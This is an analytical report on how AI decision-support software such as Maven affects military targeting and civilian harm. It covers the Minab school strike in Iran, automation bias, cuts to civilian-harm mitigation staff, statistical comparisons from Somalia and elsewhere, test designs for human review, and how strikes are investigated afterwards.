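The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Kahn and her co-authors cite its 2023 version among national policies meant to ensure human oversight of the use of force. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks a commander's options.

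The directive would cover a missile that chose its own target but not software that recommends a target for an ordinary cruise missile, even though the same false identification could send a missile into a school in either case. The law of war and the normal targeting rules still apply to strikes that Maven supports, but the directive has no requirements specific to the software, such as a minimum standard for how people must check its recommendations.

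Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute the lack of scrutiny to a flawed presumption about human involvement in decision-support systems. An officer who approves a target in seconds, based on a summary, may have little more control than one who switches on an autonomous weapon within limits he understands well. Policymakers would still understandably worry more about a weapon that can fire without a person.

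Non-binding international texts address automation bias. The US-led Political Declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, states that countries should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. That wording is broad enough to include targeting software. In May 2025, a UN group of government experts on autonomous weapons included measures against automation bias in its draft text, with the qualification "as much as possible".

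The Red Cross has called for binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021, and states such as Austria and Costa Rica want a treaty. A treaty limited to weapons that select and attack targets themselves would, like the American directive, leave out decision-support systems. Including them would be difficult because governments would have to distinguish targeting systems from ordinary databases and maps. Regulating the decision to strike, for example by requiring a check of every fixed target against a source outside the target database, would avoid that problem and apply equally to targets that people propose.

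Armed forces say people already control the decision to strike. Admiral Cooper of Centcom wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". According to an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE*, only a commander in the Israeli military can make the final decision to use force, but the article also lists automation bias as a challenge.

The reply has some merit, because a person can refuse an order that makes no sense, notice something no engineer anticipated, and be punished for recklessness. The Israeli experiment also suggests that soldiers are warier of machines than critics assume. But Cooper's statement is about who decides. People also made the final decision at Minab, and the statement would remain true even if every reviewer approved every target without looking.

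Critics ask for "meaningful human control". The phrase has no agreed definition, but it usually implies that a person has the information, time and authority to prevent a wrongful attack. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that human judgement may become a formality when AI produces recommendations faster than people can question them.

In targeting, the legal answer often depends on technical detail. If a school occupies a former barracks, for example, the lawfulness of a strike may depend on the date of a satellite image. This makes it hard to delegate the technical detail and keep only the legal judgement for human reviewers. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that "in a perfect world" software would handle the technical detail while people concentrated on larger questions, including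 compliance with the law of war.

Armed forces could gather evidence on how well human review works by recording how long reviewers spend on each target, how many they reject, and what evidence leads them to do so. A low rejection rate could mean either that the proposals were excellent or that nobody was checking them. To tell the difference, a command could add a few known schools and clinics, falsely labelled as military sites, to the target lists used in exercises and count how many its reviewers catch.

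## Using AI and specialist staff to find reasons not to strike

Software that proposes targets can also search a target list for mistakes. This may be the most useful thing AI can do for civilians, because a false alarm does so little harm. Children may die if a model wrongly labels a school as a barracks, but the opposite error only takes an analyst half an hour to discover.

Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 20 errors, and an automated check flags 12 of them along with 98 sound targets. Only 11 per cent of its 110 alerts are right, which would be a very poor rate for a system that chose what to bomb. But seven analysts could spend half an hour on every alert within one working day, while checking all 1,000 targets as closely would take them about nine days.

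Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) made an early version of this case in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, written for CNA, a research organisation that does contract work for the US military. CNA had analysed about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. In about half the cases, troops had mistaken civilians for valid targets and attacked them, although US forces in Afghanistan had assumed that the victims were usually bystanders near a valid target. If that share holds elsewhere, checks on identity could prevent much of the harm. It may not hold for fixed targets in Iran, because the enemy in Afghanistan wore no uniform and hid among civilians.

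The two researchers matched 33 kinds of AI with 26 measures armed forces can take to protect civilians, and found at least two candidates for each. They relied on their own judgement, so the result is a well-organised list of ideas that provides little evidence of how well any of them would work.

### Checking a target record

One of their proposals is to compare the image used to estimate civilian harm with a newer one taken for the attack. An analyst would then decide whether a difference, such as extra vehicles beside a building, suggests that civilians are present.

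The check depends heavily on which older image the software uses. The school in Minab had its own walls and a playground by 2018, so two images from the winter before the strike would both have shown a school, and the software would have reported no change. To catch a change from years ago, the software has to compare a recent image with the one from which someone first recorded the site as military.

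The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope connected databases and more AI will reduce errors, and that an automated comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person. Such a comparison does not need an old image. The software would take the target's coordinates and collect every public entry nearby, including map labels, business listings, school websites and official registers of clinics. It would then group entries that describe the same place, match each place to a building, and compare its function with the code in the target record. If the building is listed as "barracks" in the record and "primary school" on a website, an analyst would receive both descriptions with their dates.

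Matching is difficult partly because spellings vary. News organisations alone use Shajareh, Shajarah and Shajarat for the first word of the Minab school's name. A map pin can also be slightly misplaced, which matters when a school is next to a base. Language models could help with spelling, translation and context. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) argued that such models could fill gaps in analysts' thinking if they supplement analysts rather than replace them. Staff would do better to search a stored copy of the public data, because looking up 1,000 sites on a live service could reveal the target list.

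This check might well have caught the error in Minab. ProPublica cites visual investigations that found maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013. It was still inside the base's outer wall then, so an analyst could have taken it for a naval training school. By 2018 the playground would have made that interpretation difficult.

To keep the no-strike list current, software could run the same search across a whole region for schools and clinics that the list omits, and a person would confirm each addition. Removing a site should remain a commander's decision, since a wrong removal is far more dangerous than a wrong addition. Lewis and Ilachinski noted that studies of daily life around a target tend to record the locations of threats but not of civilian or humanitarian sites, which biases the reader towards seeing a threat. A fuller list would help correct that bias.

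How often the search runs also matters. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), an NPR report, says that a public health clinic on the Minab base was also hit. Satellite images show a wall separating the clinic from the rest of the base from around 2024, and local media reported its opening in 2025. A list last updated in 2023 would have missed it, while a monthly search would probably have found the news coverage. But that coverage also reported that the commander-in-chief of the Revolutionary Guard cut the ribbon, and a model could have mistaken his visit for evidence that the site was military.

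### Looking for civilians just before launch

According to Lewis and Ilachinski, the unnoticed entry of people or vehicles into the target area was among the leading causes of civilian harm in recent US operations. Drone operators often zoom in on the target in the last moments before a strike and lose sight of its surroundings. In Afghanistan, crews learned to zoom out before deciding to fire. A detector could constantly monitor the wider view and alert the crew when someone entered the danger area, which might give them time to delay firing or steer the weapon away.

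Software could also look for the red cross, the red crescent and the blue emblem of cultural sites. Crews sometimes miss these symbols because they are concentrating on a threat or using an infrared sensor that makes colours hard to tell apart. Software that receives only the infrared picture would have the same difficulty. Lewis and Ilachinski mention Australian field experiments that showed such recognition to be useful. It would not help protect schools, which have no emblem, and would probably do little for a hospital like the one in Kunduz, whose markings were not readily visible at night.

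Both checks need good video. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites the Air Force inspector general's conclusion that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the mistaken Kabul strike of 2021. Video also cannot show everyone. Lewis and Ilachinski describe confirmed cases of families hiding in buildings where fighting was heavy and troops believed no civilians remained.

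A more basic problem is that counting people does not correct a false identification. If a detector counts 150 people entering a school that staff believe is a barracks, staff may take the number as confirmation. To expose the mistake, the detector would also have to tell pupils from soldiers.

An alert then has to reach someone who can act on it. Lewis and Ilachinski thought AI might be able to pause an attack when certain risk factors were present. In their example, a helicopter crew saw two figures digging in a road and suspected they were laying a bomb. The crew did not have to fire at once, so they moved to another angle and saw that the figures were children. A software pause could give crews and planners the same chance to look again by holding a disputed target until a named officer has reviewed the conflicting evidence and written down a reason to proceed.

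### What Palantir added to Maven

After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that go back over the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to rule it out, according to the Los Angeles Times. They also point out contradictions and mistakes that people may have overlooked. The newspaper's source was one unnamed person familiar with the matter, who also said the work had already caught some anomalies.

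That claim is plausible but too vague to support much confidence. An anomaly could be a mistyped date or a hospital recorded as a command post. Outsiders would need to know how many targets the functions had checked, how many alerts proved correct and how many known errors the functions had missed. The Pentagon could run the functions on the target list from 27 February 2026 and see whether they flagged the school and the clinic. Since the engineers probably had Minab in mind when they built them, a fair test would also include older mistakes from other countries.

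The errors these functions can find also depend on what they read. If they only re-read intelligence already in Maven, they could find an old date, two conflicting function codes, or coordinates that do not match an address, but not a false record that is consistent throughout. They would also have missed the analyst's 2019 note about the Minab site unless they could open the separate tool that held it.

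The Decoder reports that the Pentagon later announced an initiative on agentic AI, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The Decoder describes the initiative as a move towards the connected systems some experts want. The announcement is evidence of what the Pentagon intends, but not of how well any automated check performs.

### How automated checks can fail

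Public data is missing for many civilian sites. A village clinic may have no website, and people who have fled their homes may hold classes in a shop. War makes the gaps worse, as when Iran shut down the internet on the day of the Minab strike. As with image comparisons, a search that finds nothing does not confirm that the target is military.

Public data can also be false. An army could register a fake school on a map service or paint a red crescent on an ammunition store, and Lewis and Ilachinski acknowledge that a protected symbol may be a trick. If one map entry were enough to cancel a strike, an army could protect any depot with almost no effort. If the entry only prompts an analyst to check the site, the attacker loses some time. The analyst can then give more weight to evidence that would be very hard to fake, such as dated images of children in a yard over several years, than to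 a map entry created last week.

Some evidence suggests that public reports can be reliable despite deliberate deception. Lewis and Ilachinski recount a 2009 contest in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put ten red weather balloons at undisclosed places across the United States. A team from MIT located all ten within nine hours using social media, despite efforts to mislead it. But anyone could walk up to a balloon and look, whereas few people in wartime Iran could safely photograph a building next to a naval base and post the picture.

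Too many alerts can be as harmful as too few. Suppose staff run four different checks, and each wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound targets. If the false alarms are independent, at least one check will flag about 34 per cent of the 980 sound targets, or 337 of them. Examining those 337 for half an hour each would take almost 170 hours. Staff under pressure may start dismissing alerts unread. If they dismiss half at random and a check flags 12 real errors, they will examine only about six of them. Ranking the alerts would help. A conflict between the labels "barracks" and "primary school" should rank well above a new fence.

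The last weakness is that sources may seem independent when they aren't, which is easy to overlook in public data. Five online directories may all have copied one listing, so their agreement is worth little more than a single entry. The no-strike list isn't fully independent of the target database either, because its first draft comes from that database. Comparing the two may therefore not reveal a mistake that both contain.

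### The staff who look for civilian harm

Civilian-harm mitigation teams do much of this work by hand. Michigan Public reports that they help commanders confirm that targets are military, help compile no-strike lists, and suggest smaller or more precise weapons. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* adds that they map population density, infrastructure and essential services, and some act as a red team that challenges the planners' assumptions. After a strike, they assess reports of harm and pass on the lessons. The article's author works for the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a group that campaigns for such programmes.

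The United States built these teams after two decades of errors. In 2018 Congress passed a law requiring a policy on civilian casualties. Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, went further in response to the Kabul strike of August 2021 and a New York Times series on other air strikes. The Pentagon published an action plan in August 2022, and the Department of Defense's *DOD Creates New Infrastructure Focused on Mitigating Harm to Civilians* described reducing harm to civilians as a "strategic and moral imperative". About 200 people eventually worked on the programme, including staff at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence near the Pentagon.

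Earlier experience in Afghanistan suggests that specialists can reduce civilian harm. From 2009, a CNA-led team analysed incidents during the war, and commanders changed their rules for air strikes and checkpoints in response. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within the first year. In January 2011 the analysts noticed the rate of harm rising in several types of operation and warned headquarters, which changed its methods. The rate then fell again. However, CNA was assessing its own advice, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in the fighting.

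Troops had stopped firing warning shots at checkpoints because a few of the shots had hurt civilians. The same analysis showed that this led to more harm overall, because it removed one of the only ways to warn approaching drivers.

The 2022 programme had much less time to produce results. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. The department had not fully met any by the deadline at the end of September. Some of the causes, including slow hiring and weak guidance from the steering committee, predated the Trump administration's cuts.

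### The cuts and the Pentagon's reasons

Soon after becoming defence secretary in January 2025, Pete Hegseth gave the senior commanders three options for cutting the programme. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, lists them as cutting 65 per cent of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, or closing the programme. Nine commanders chose the first option, while two rejected all three and asked to keep the whole programme.

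Central Command wanted to keep its whole team and warned in a memo that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". The command had an interest in keeping its own staff, but it was also arguing against its new superior's known views, and it gave the warning about a year before Minab.

The Pentagon made deep cuts anyway. Accounts differ on the numbers, perhaps because some count approved posts and others count people. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) draws on an unreleased Pentagon report for the Center's figures.

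| Group | Staff before the cuts | Staff after the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | Just under 200 (Defense One) | About two dozen, some part-time (Defense One); fewer than 20 (Los Angeles Times) |
| Central Command's team | 16 (Defense One); 10 (Los Angeles Times) | 1 |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 (Turse) | 9 (Turse) |

Central Command had said the team needed at least nine people to function. ProPublica reports that the command later refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign, and Michigan Public reports that commands were paying for analysts from their own budgets, so the single remaining specialist may have had some help.

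Current and former officials told ProPublica that Hegseth considered the programme "woke" and out of step with "maximum lethality". He later told generals and admirals that there would be no more "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". The Spokesman-Review reports that senators had already asked him at his confirmation hearing about his past comments that restrictive rules had made it harder to defeat enemies.

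In February 2025, the Army's acting secretary argued more specifically that the programme was redundant. Other critics have said that the law of war and normal targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that extra oversight could make commanders hesitate. Ordinary targeting staff already have a duty to verify targets, but a second check is wasteful only if it repeats the first, and these teams were supposed to bring different information, such as where people live and which buildings they use. The Joint Staff disagreed with the Army, and Central Command said the programme had made its strikes more accurate.

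The inspector general reported that, as of April 2026, Hegseth had announced no decision on the proposed changes, although parts of the department had already ended funding, lost staff and stopped holding steering meetings. The inspector general warned that the department may not be complying with a policy that federal law requires. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that it was complying because it had appointed a responsible official and the Center still had full-time staff. The inspector general answered that the law also requires the official and the Center to do specific work.

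No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that this was partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, so a larger team would have made no difference unless planners had also shown it the targets.

With access, ten people spending half an hour on each target could have checked 1,000 targets in a little over six working days, while one person would have needed about three months. It is unclear whether the team's usual checks would have raised doubts about the school.

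According to Turse, the Center has been developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments while scrapping a database of civilian-harm records. This is an odd combination, because engineers would need records of confirmed mistakes to test whether an automated check can recognise new ones.

The programme may partly return. In April 2026 Colby proposed restoring it with 70 full-time staff, and Defense One reports that the commanders supported him. The regional commands could rebuild their teams, and the Center would move from the Army to the Joint Staff. Colby's memo justified the posts by the need to investigate harm, report to Congress and pay victims, which all happen after a strike. The Straits Times reported that in October Central Command hosted a symposium on reducing civilian harm. Funding is less certain. Congress provided $11.6 million for fiscal year 2026, compared with the $72.8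 million a year that the Pentagon had once estimated it needed, and Just Security found no dedicated funding in the department's 2027 request.

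## Whether AI has changed how often civilians are struck

Finding out whether civilians have become safer since armed forces adopted AI requires comparing whole campaigns before and after adoption. The only published attempt appears to concern Somalia, where the United States has carried out airstrikes against the Islamist group al-Shabaab since 2007.

### Somalia before and after Maven

According to Katrina Manson's reporting, Maven's image-recognition software reached US special forces at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, a joint investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, compared the two years before that month with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the investigation, gives these figures, from which the last row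 follows by division:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

At the earlier toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for the other 19.

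The share of harmful strikes rose from roughly 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153, but this is weak evidence that the risk per strike increased. If the risk had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about a quarter of the time.

The rules also changed in early 2017, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened the requirement that commanders there have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to use private contractors more extensively. Shabibi acknowledges these factors. Because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, he considers it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

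Much of the surge seems to have begun before Maven arrived. The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the US military, counts 19 strikes in 2016 and dates the first reports of Trump's directive to 30 March 2017. If Airwars' figure for 2016 is similar, more than 40 of the 64 "before" strikes took place in 2017, most of them probably under the looser rules. The Intercept (2025) reports that attacks in Somalia tripled after Trump relaxed the rules. Counting strikes month by month would show whether the rise sped up after December.

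December 2017 is also only the date the software was delivered. Kraus recounts that the special forces disconnected it at first, so some strikes in the "after" period must have taken place without it.

The death counts are uncertain too. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had admitted only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in April 2018, in more than a decade of operations. Yet The Intercept (2019) reported that the command's own files listed 14 allegations for 2018 alone, two of which it deemed credible. The 2019 report suggested the command might be counting every man of military age as a combatant.

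Airwars has published more than one total. Its archived page *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that declared or likely US actions have killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007. Shabibi's minimum for just four of those years is 104, which is higher than the page's minimum for the whole period. His figure probably includes alleged strikes for which US responsibility is less certain, and any that another force carried out would distort the comparison. Much of the information on strikes before 2019 also came from a different organisation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, so the collection method may have changed halfway through the "after" period.

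Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia is sound, since none of the measures improved. But the figures can't show that Maven increased harm either, and they are compatible with Maven having prevented some deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have caused.

### The van at Barisha

Manson's book also revealed Maven's part in a strike in Syria. On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Barakat Ahmad Barakat, a farm labourer, was on his way home from an olive press in a van with two friends. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi's retelling of the book, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's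 right hand.

The Pentagon said the men were enemy combatants who had ignored warning shots. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) examined the military's confidential report, which NPR had sued to obtain. The shots landed 15 to 20 metres ahead of the van, so even at 15 miles per hour the driver would have had only two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. A pilot took explosions from the van as a sign of weapons on board, but investigators could not establish what had exploded. The Pentagon gave no evidence that the men were combatants beyond the troops' split-second assessment, and it never contacted Barakat. It later opened a second review but has not released the results.

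If the book is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and a test of the software's accuracy would count Barisha as a success. The troops made the error when they judged the van hostile, about a minute after they saw it approach the junction near the compound. Better detection may therefore have led to civilian deaths at Barisha, because it gave people under pressure one more ambiguous object to judge.

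It is hard to tell what would have happened without the software. The troops might never have noticed the van, and the three men might have got home. But the road led towards US soldiers about 340 metres ahead, who might have fired on the van themselves. The evidence for Maven's role comes from Manson's reporting, and NPR's article does not mention AI.

The US military may not know which of its strikes involved Maven. In February 2024, it carried out 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in one night, and an official later said that Maven had helped choose the targets. Press.lv's *Проект Maven*, a Russian-language article from Latvia, reports that a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, died in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim. The military acknowledged that its strike had probably killed him, but said it could not tell whether AI had been used in that attack.

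### The evidence behind claims that AI saves lives

A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to protecting civilians in war. A member of the Maven team who had seen US forces fire on their own side in 2011 went further, telling Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". In the published comparison from US Army exercises, human analysts identified more objects correctly than Maven did, which contradicts that claim.

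Kraus also quotes a Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven and complained that people who say AI will save lives "don't really specify how". Kraus replies that AI can rapidly spot civilians and warning signs that people miss. This could plausibly save lives, but Kraus considers the overall effect unclear and does not claim that anyone has measured it.

The public evidence for the claim consists mainly of individual successes, figures on speed and the judgement of people who built or used the systems. Armed forces may have classified results that support it, but a government that wanted to persuade the public could release a rate of wrong identifications without revealing how the software works.

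Shortly after the Minab strike, Marcus argued in *Is AI already killing people by accident?* that no one will know whether AI is helping or hurting until the military studies collateral damage empirically. He suggested studying each use separately, because AI might help with planning but still make more errors in targeting.

### A lower error rate can still mean more errors

Claims about accuracy concern the error rate, which is the share of strikes that hit the wrong target. The number of wrong strikes also depends on how many strikes there are:

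wrong strikes = error rate × number of strikes

Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes a day and gets 2 per cent wrong, or two a day. It then adopts AI, which halves the error rate to 1 per cent and lets it carry out 1,000 strikes a day. It now makes ten mistakes a day, five times as many as before. To make fewer mistakes than it did before AI, the force would have to bring its error rate below 0.2 per cent at that pace.

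However, a daily count can make the faster force look worse even when it makes fewer mistakes overall. If both versions of the force have the same 10,000 targets, the slow one makes 200 mistakes over 100 days and the fast one makes 100 over ten days, so using AI results in 100 fewer wrongful strikes on civilians.

The advantage disappears if the force uses its spare capacity to find more targets. Another 10,000 strikes at a 2 per cent error rate would add 200 mistakes, for a total of 300. The second batch would probably have a higher error rate, since the surest targets would already have been hit. The Israeli officers' accounts of pressure for more targets suggest that a longer target list is a real possibility.

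### Iran

Citing Central Command's figures, Manson said on Bateman and Manson's podcast that US forces had hit about 6,000 targets in Iran within ten days, including 1,000 on the first day. That is an average of about 560 targets a day from the second day to the tenth. The total was 7,800 when she recorded the interview, which came out on 27 March 2026.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* gives the higher figure of 13,500 strikes and links it to a Reuters story of 20 March, which looks too early for so high a total. A force may strike one target several times, so 7,800 targets and 13,500 strikes could both be right, but the source of the larger number needs checking.

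Records of civilian harm are much thinner. Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* reports that US attacks had killed at least 1,332 Iranian civilians by 6 March. Israel was also bombing Iran that week, so the figure may include people Israeli forces killed. The article also uses the early, high count of more than 175 dead at the school in Minab.

Even by the lower counts, the Minab strike alone caused roughly an eighth of the reported deaths. A death toll is therefore a poor measure of how often a military picks the wrong target, because one error at a crowded school can kill more people than dozens of errors at empty warehouses.

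If the school and the nearby clinic were the only misidentified sites among 7,800 targets, the error rate would be about 0.03 per cent. That would be remarkably low, but it counts only errors that outsiders discovered. If the true rate were 1 per cent, 78 targets would have been wrong, and many could be houses or workshops that no foreign reporter has visited. The public record does not show which figure is closer to the truth, and there is no comparable US campaign against Iran without AI to use as a baseline.

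### Why Gaza's toll cannot be assigned to a system

Israeli forces in Gaza have attacked some targets that AI systems proposed and others that people found. Outsiders cannot tell which deaths resulted from strikes that software helped select. Even a complete list of AI-supported strikes would not show what officers would have bombed without the software.

A large share of civilian deaths may also have little to do with mistaken identity. Suppose an air force bombs 100 houses because software has marked a man in each as a militant, and the software is right about 90 of them. Each man is at home with five relatives, and everyone inside dies. The bombs kill 60 civilians in the ten houses where the software was wrong and 450 in the 90 where it was right, so perfect identification would have prevented only 60 of the 510 civilian deaths.

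Marcus similarly thinks the biggest problem in Gaza was the decision to tolerate many civilian casualties, not necessarily the algorithms. Jon Bateman, Manson's interviewer and a former Pentagon official, puts more of the blame on AI, which he thinks allowed Israel to attack at a speed and scale probably beyond what its military could responsibly process. The two explanations are compatible, since an army that accepts many deaths per strike will kill more people if software gives it more targets.

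The rules seem to matter in American campaigns as well. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a study, backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, that used Airwars data from 2007 to May 2025 to examine 884 air operations. The study linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much civilian harm commanders may accept. In the first months of Trump's second term, the operations killed 2.3 civilians for every combatant, the highest ratio under any of the presidents examined. The enemy and terrain also changed from one president to the next, so the link is suggestive rather than proven, but it is still a good reason to compare AI-supported strikes only with others under the same rules.

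### What a fair test would need

A fair test would have two teams assess the same sites, one with AI and one without. Both teams would have the same intelligence and deadline, and neither would see the other's answers. Investigators would then use visits, interviews and local registers to establish what each site was on the day of the assessment. They would have to include sites that nobody struck, because otherwise they could not count the military targets a team wrongly spared.

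The invented results below, for 900 military and 100 civilian sites, show why the categories need separate counts:

| Result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian sites wrongly approved for attack | 20 | 12 |
| Schools and hospitals among them | 2 | 5 |
| Military sites wrongly spared | 60 | 150 |

The AI team did much better on the first row, but it approved more schools and hospitals as targets, which a single error rate would hide. It also spared 90 more military sites, so its software may simply have required stronger evidence, and the other team might have matched its results by doing the same.

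The test would have to be large because errors are rare. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 2 to 1 per cent, researchers would need about 2,300 targets in each group if the teams assessed separate lists. About 800 could be enough if both teams assessed the same targets and the AI introduced no new errors. Few of these targets would be schools or hospitals, so the researchers would have to add known ones.

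They should also run the test at wartime speed. If the teams had equal deadlines, the test would measure whether AI improves judgement on a given target. A second round could give the team using AI as many targets per hour as AI users handle in a real campaign, since a force may use the time it saves to carry out more strikes.

A cheaper study could use records the Pentagon may already have. Kraus reports that Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. Researchers with access could compare units that had the software with units still waiting for it, in the same months and under the same rules. This would be much more convincing than the Somalia comparison, although the busiest units may have received the software first.

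Some of the necessary data exist, but no one appears to have put them together:

| Data | What exists | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strikes | Published totals for Somalia and partial ones for Iran | US regional commands |
| Which strikes used AI, and how | Probably software logs, perhaps incomplete | The Pentagon and the Israeli military; possibly contractors |
| The same targets judged with and without AI | Exercise results for recognising objects, but no known test of decisions to strike | The Pentagon |
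| What each site really was | Satellite images, interviews and casualty records for some sites | Airwars, UN investigators, local authorities and armed forces |
| Schools and hospitals counted separately | Function codes in target databases, and outside records of individual attacks | Intelligence agencies and human rights groups |
| Sites considered but spared | Probably target lists and records of rejected proposals | Armed forces |

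Outside groups cannot fill the gaps with death tolls. Airwars estimates that US actions across all the country's wars likely killed between 4,931 and 19,623 civilians in 2017. That range is so wide that the error rate could easily halve without the change being visible in the totals. To detect such a change, armed forces would have to match their own strike logs with findings from the ground.

DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. The command still publishes the number of strikes in Somalia. By the end of November 2026, that number was already more than two-thirds of the number Airwars counted in the two years after Maven's arrival.

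## How strikes on protected sites are judged afterwards

After a strike kills civilians, the armed force that launched it usually investigates first, and it holds most of the evidence. Outsiders can examine the damage, interview survivors and buy satellite images, but they can rarely read the target folder or question the officers who approved the attack. Reviews of a strike therefore differ in how much evidence the reviewers can see, as well as in what they can decide.

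| Route | What it can decide | Who sees the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary military review | Whether the force probably caused the harm | Usually staff of the command that carried out the strike |
| Full military investigation | What happened and why | Appointed officers with access to classified files and the staff involved |
| Discipline | Whether a service member deserves a reprimand, removal or similar penalty | Commanders |
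| Court martial | Whether a service member committed a crime | Military judge, jury, prosecution and defence; the public may see only unclassified parts |
| UN fact-finding mission | Whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that someone broke the law | Investigators, who depend on witnesses, public sources and whatever governments provide |
| International criminal court | Whether an individual is guilty of an international crime | Judges, prosecution and defence, though states can withhold secrets |
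| Claim by one state against another | Whether a state broke its obligations and owes reparation | Judges or negotiators, who see mainly what the two governments submit |
| Payment to victims | Whether to pay, and how much | The government that pays |

### The Pentagon's inquiries into Minab

US officials knew within hours that American forces had hit the school, according to Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), which cites officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry. Press TV is Iran's state broadcaster and so a weak source on the US military's internal affairs, but the claim is plausible because the military has to program a destination into every Tomahawk it launches.

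By March, a preliminary review had found that US forces were probably responsible. The Straits Times reports that the Pentagon then elevated the inquiry but published no preliminary findings. The Jerusalem Post describes an independent investigation, presumably the same one, that began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. "Independent" probably means separate from Central Command, since the investigators still answer to the Pentagon.

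On 19 June, KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's inquiry into the strike was in its final stages. On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A demand from individual lawmakers has no legal force, though a congressional committee can subpoena documents and question officials in closed session. In mid-September the Pentagon still called its investigation "ongoing".

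In June, President Trump cited an investigation when he said that "nobody" had purposefully attacked a girls' school. This may well be true, but it leaves open whether someone was reckless. While its inquiry is secret, a government can cite the favourable findings and withhold the rest.

A slow investigation is, on its own, weak evidence of a cover-up. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait the day after the Minab strike, and the Army briefed at least three of their families on its inquiry in mid-November, more than eight months later. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes a heavily redacted report of nearly 400 pages that the Army has not made public. The delay over Minab is more suspicious because of the reported plan to hold the Minab report until after the November elections.

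One of the American families had about three hours to question officers, and some relatives still complained of a lack of accountability. The parents in Minab, as citizens of an enemy state, are unlikely to get a chance to question officers at all.

### From findings to punishment

The Kuwait inquiry did not recommend disciplining anyone. An official quoted in The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait* said that the investigators were establishing facts, and that an inquiry into wrongdoing would have required a different approach. The Minab report could similarly describe many failures without addressing whether anyone should be held responsible for them.

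Earlier cases led to few penalties. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six over the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. After the Kunduz hospital strike, the US military imposed administrative penalties but charged no one with a crime, and it punished no one for the 2021 Kabul strike.

In *When Intelligence Fails*, Orenstein (2026) suggests a court martial for dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for US service members. In a passage quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *minab revisited* (2026), he calls this more realistic than a war crimes charge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the accused had a legal duty and culpably neglected it, but not that the accused intended to strike a school.

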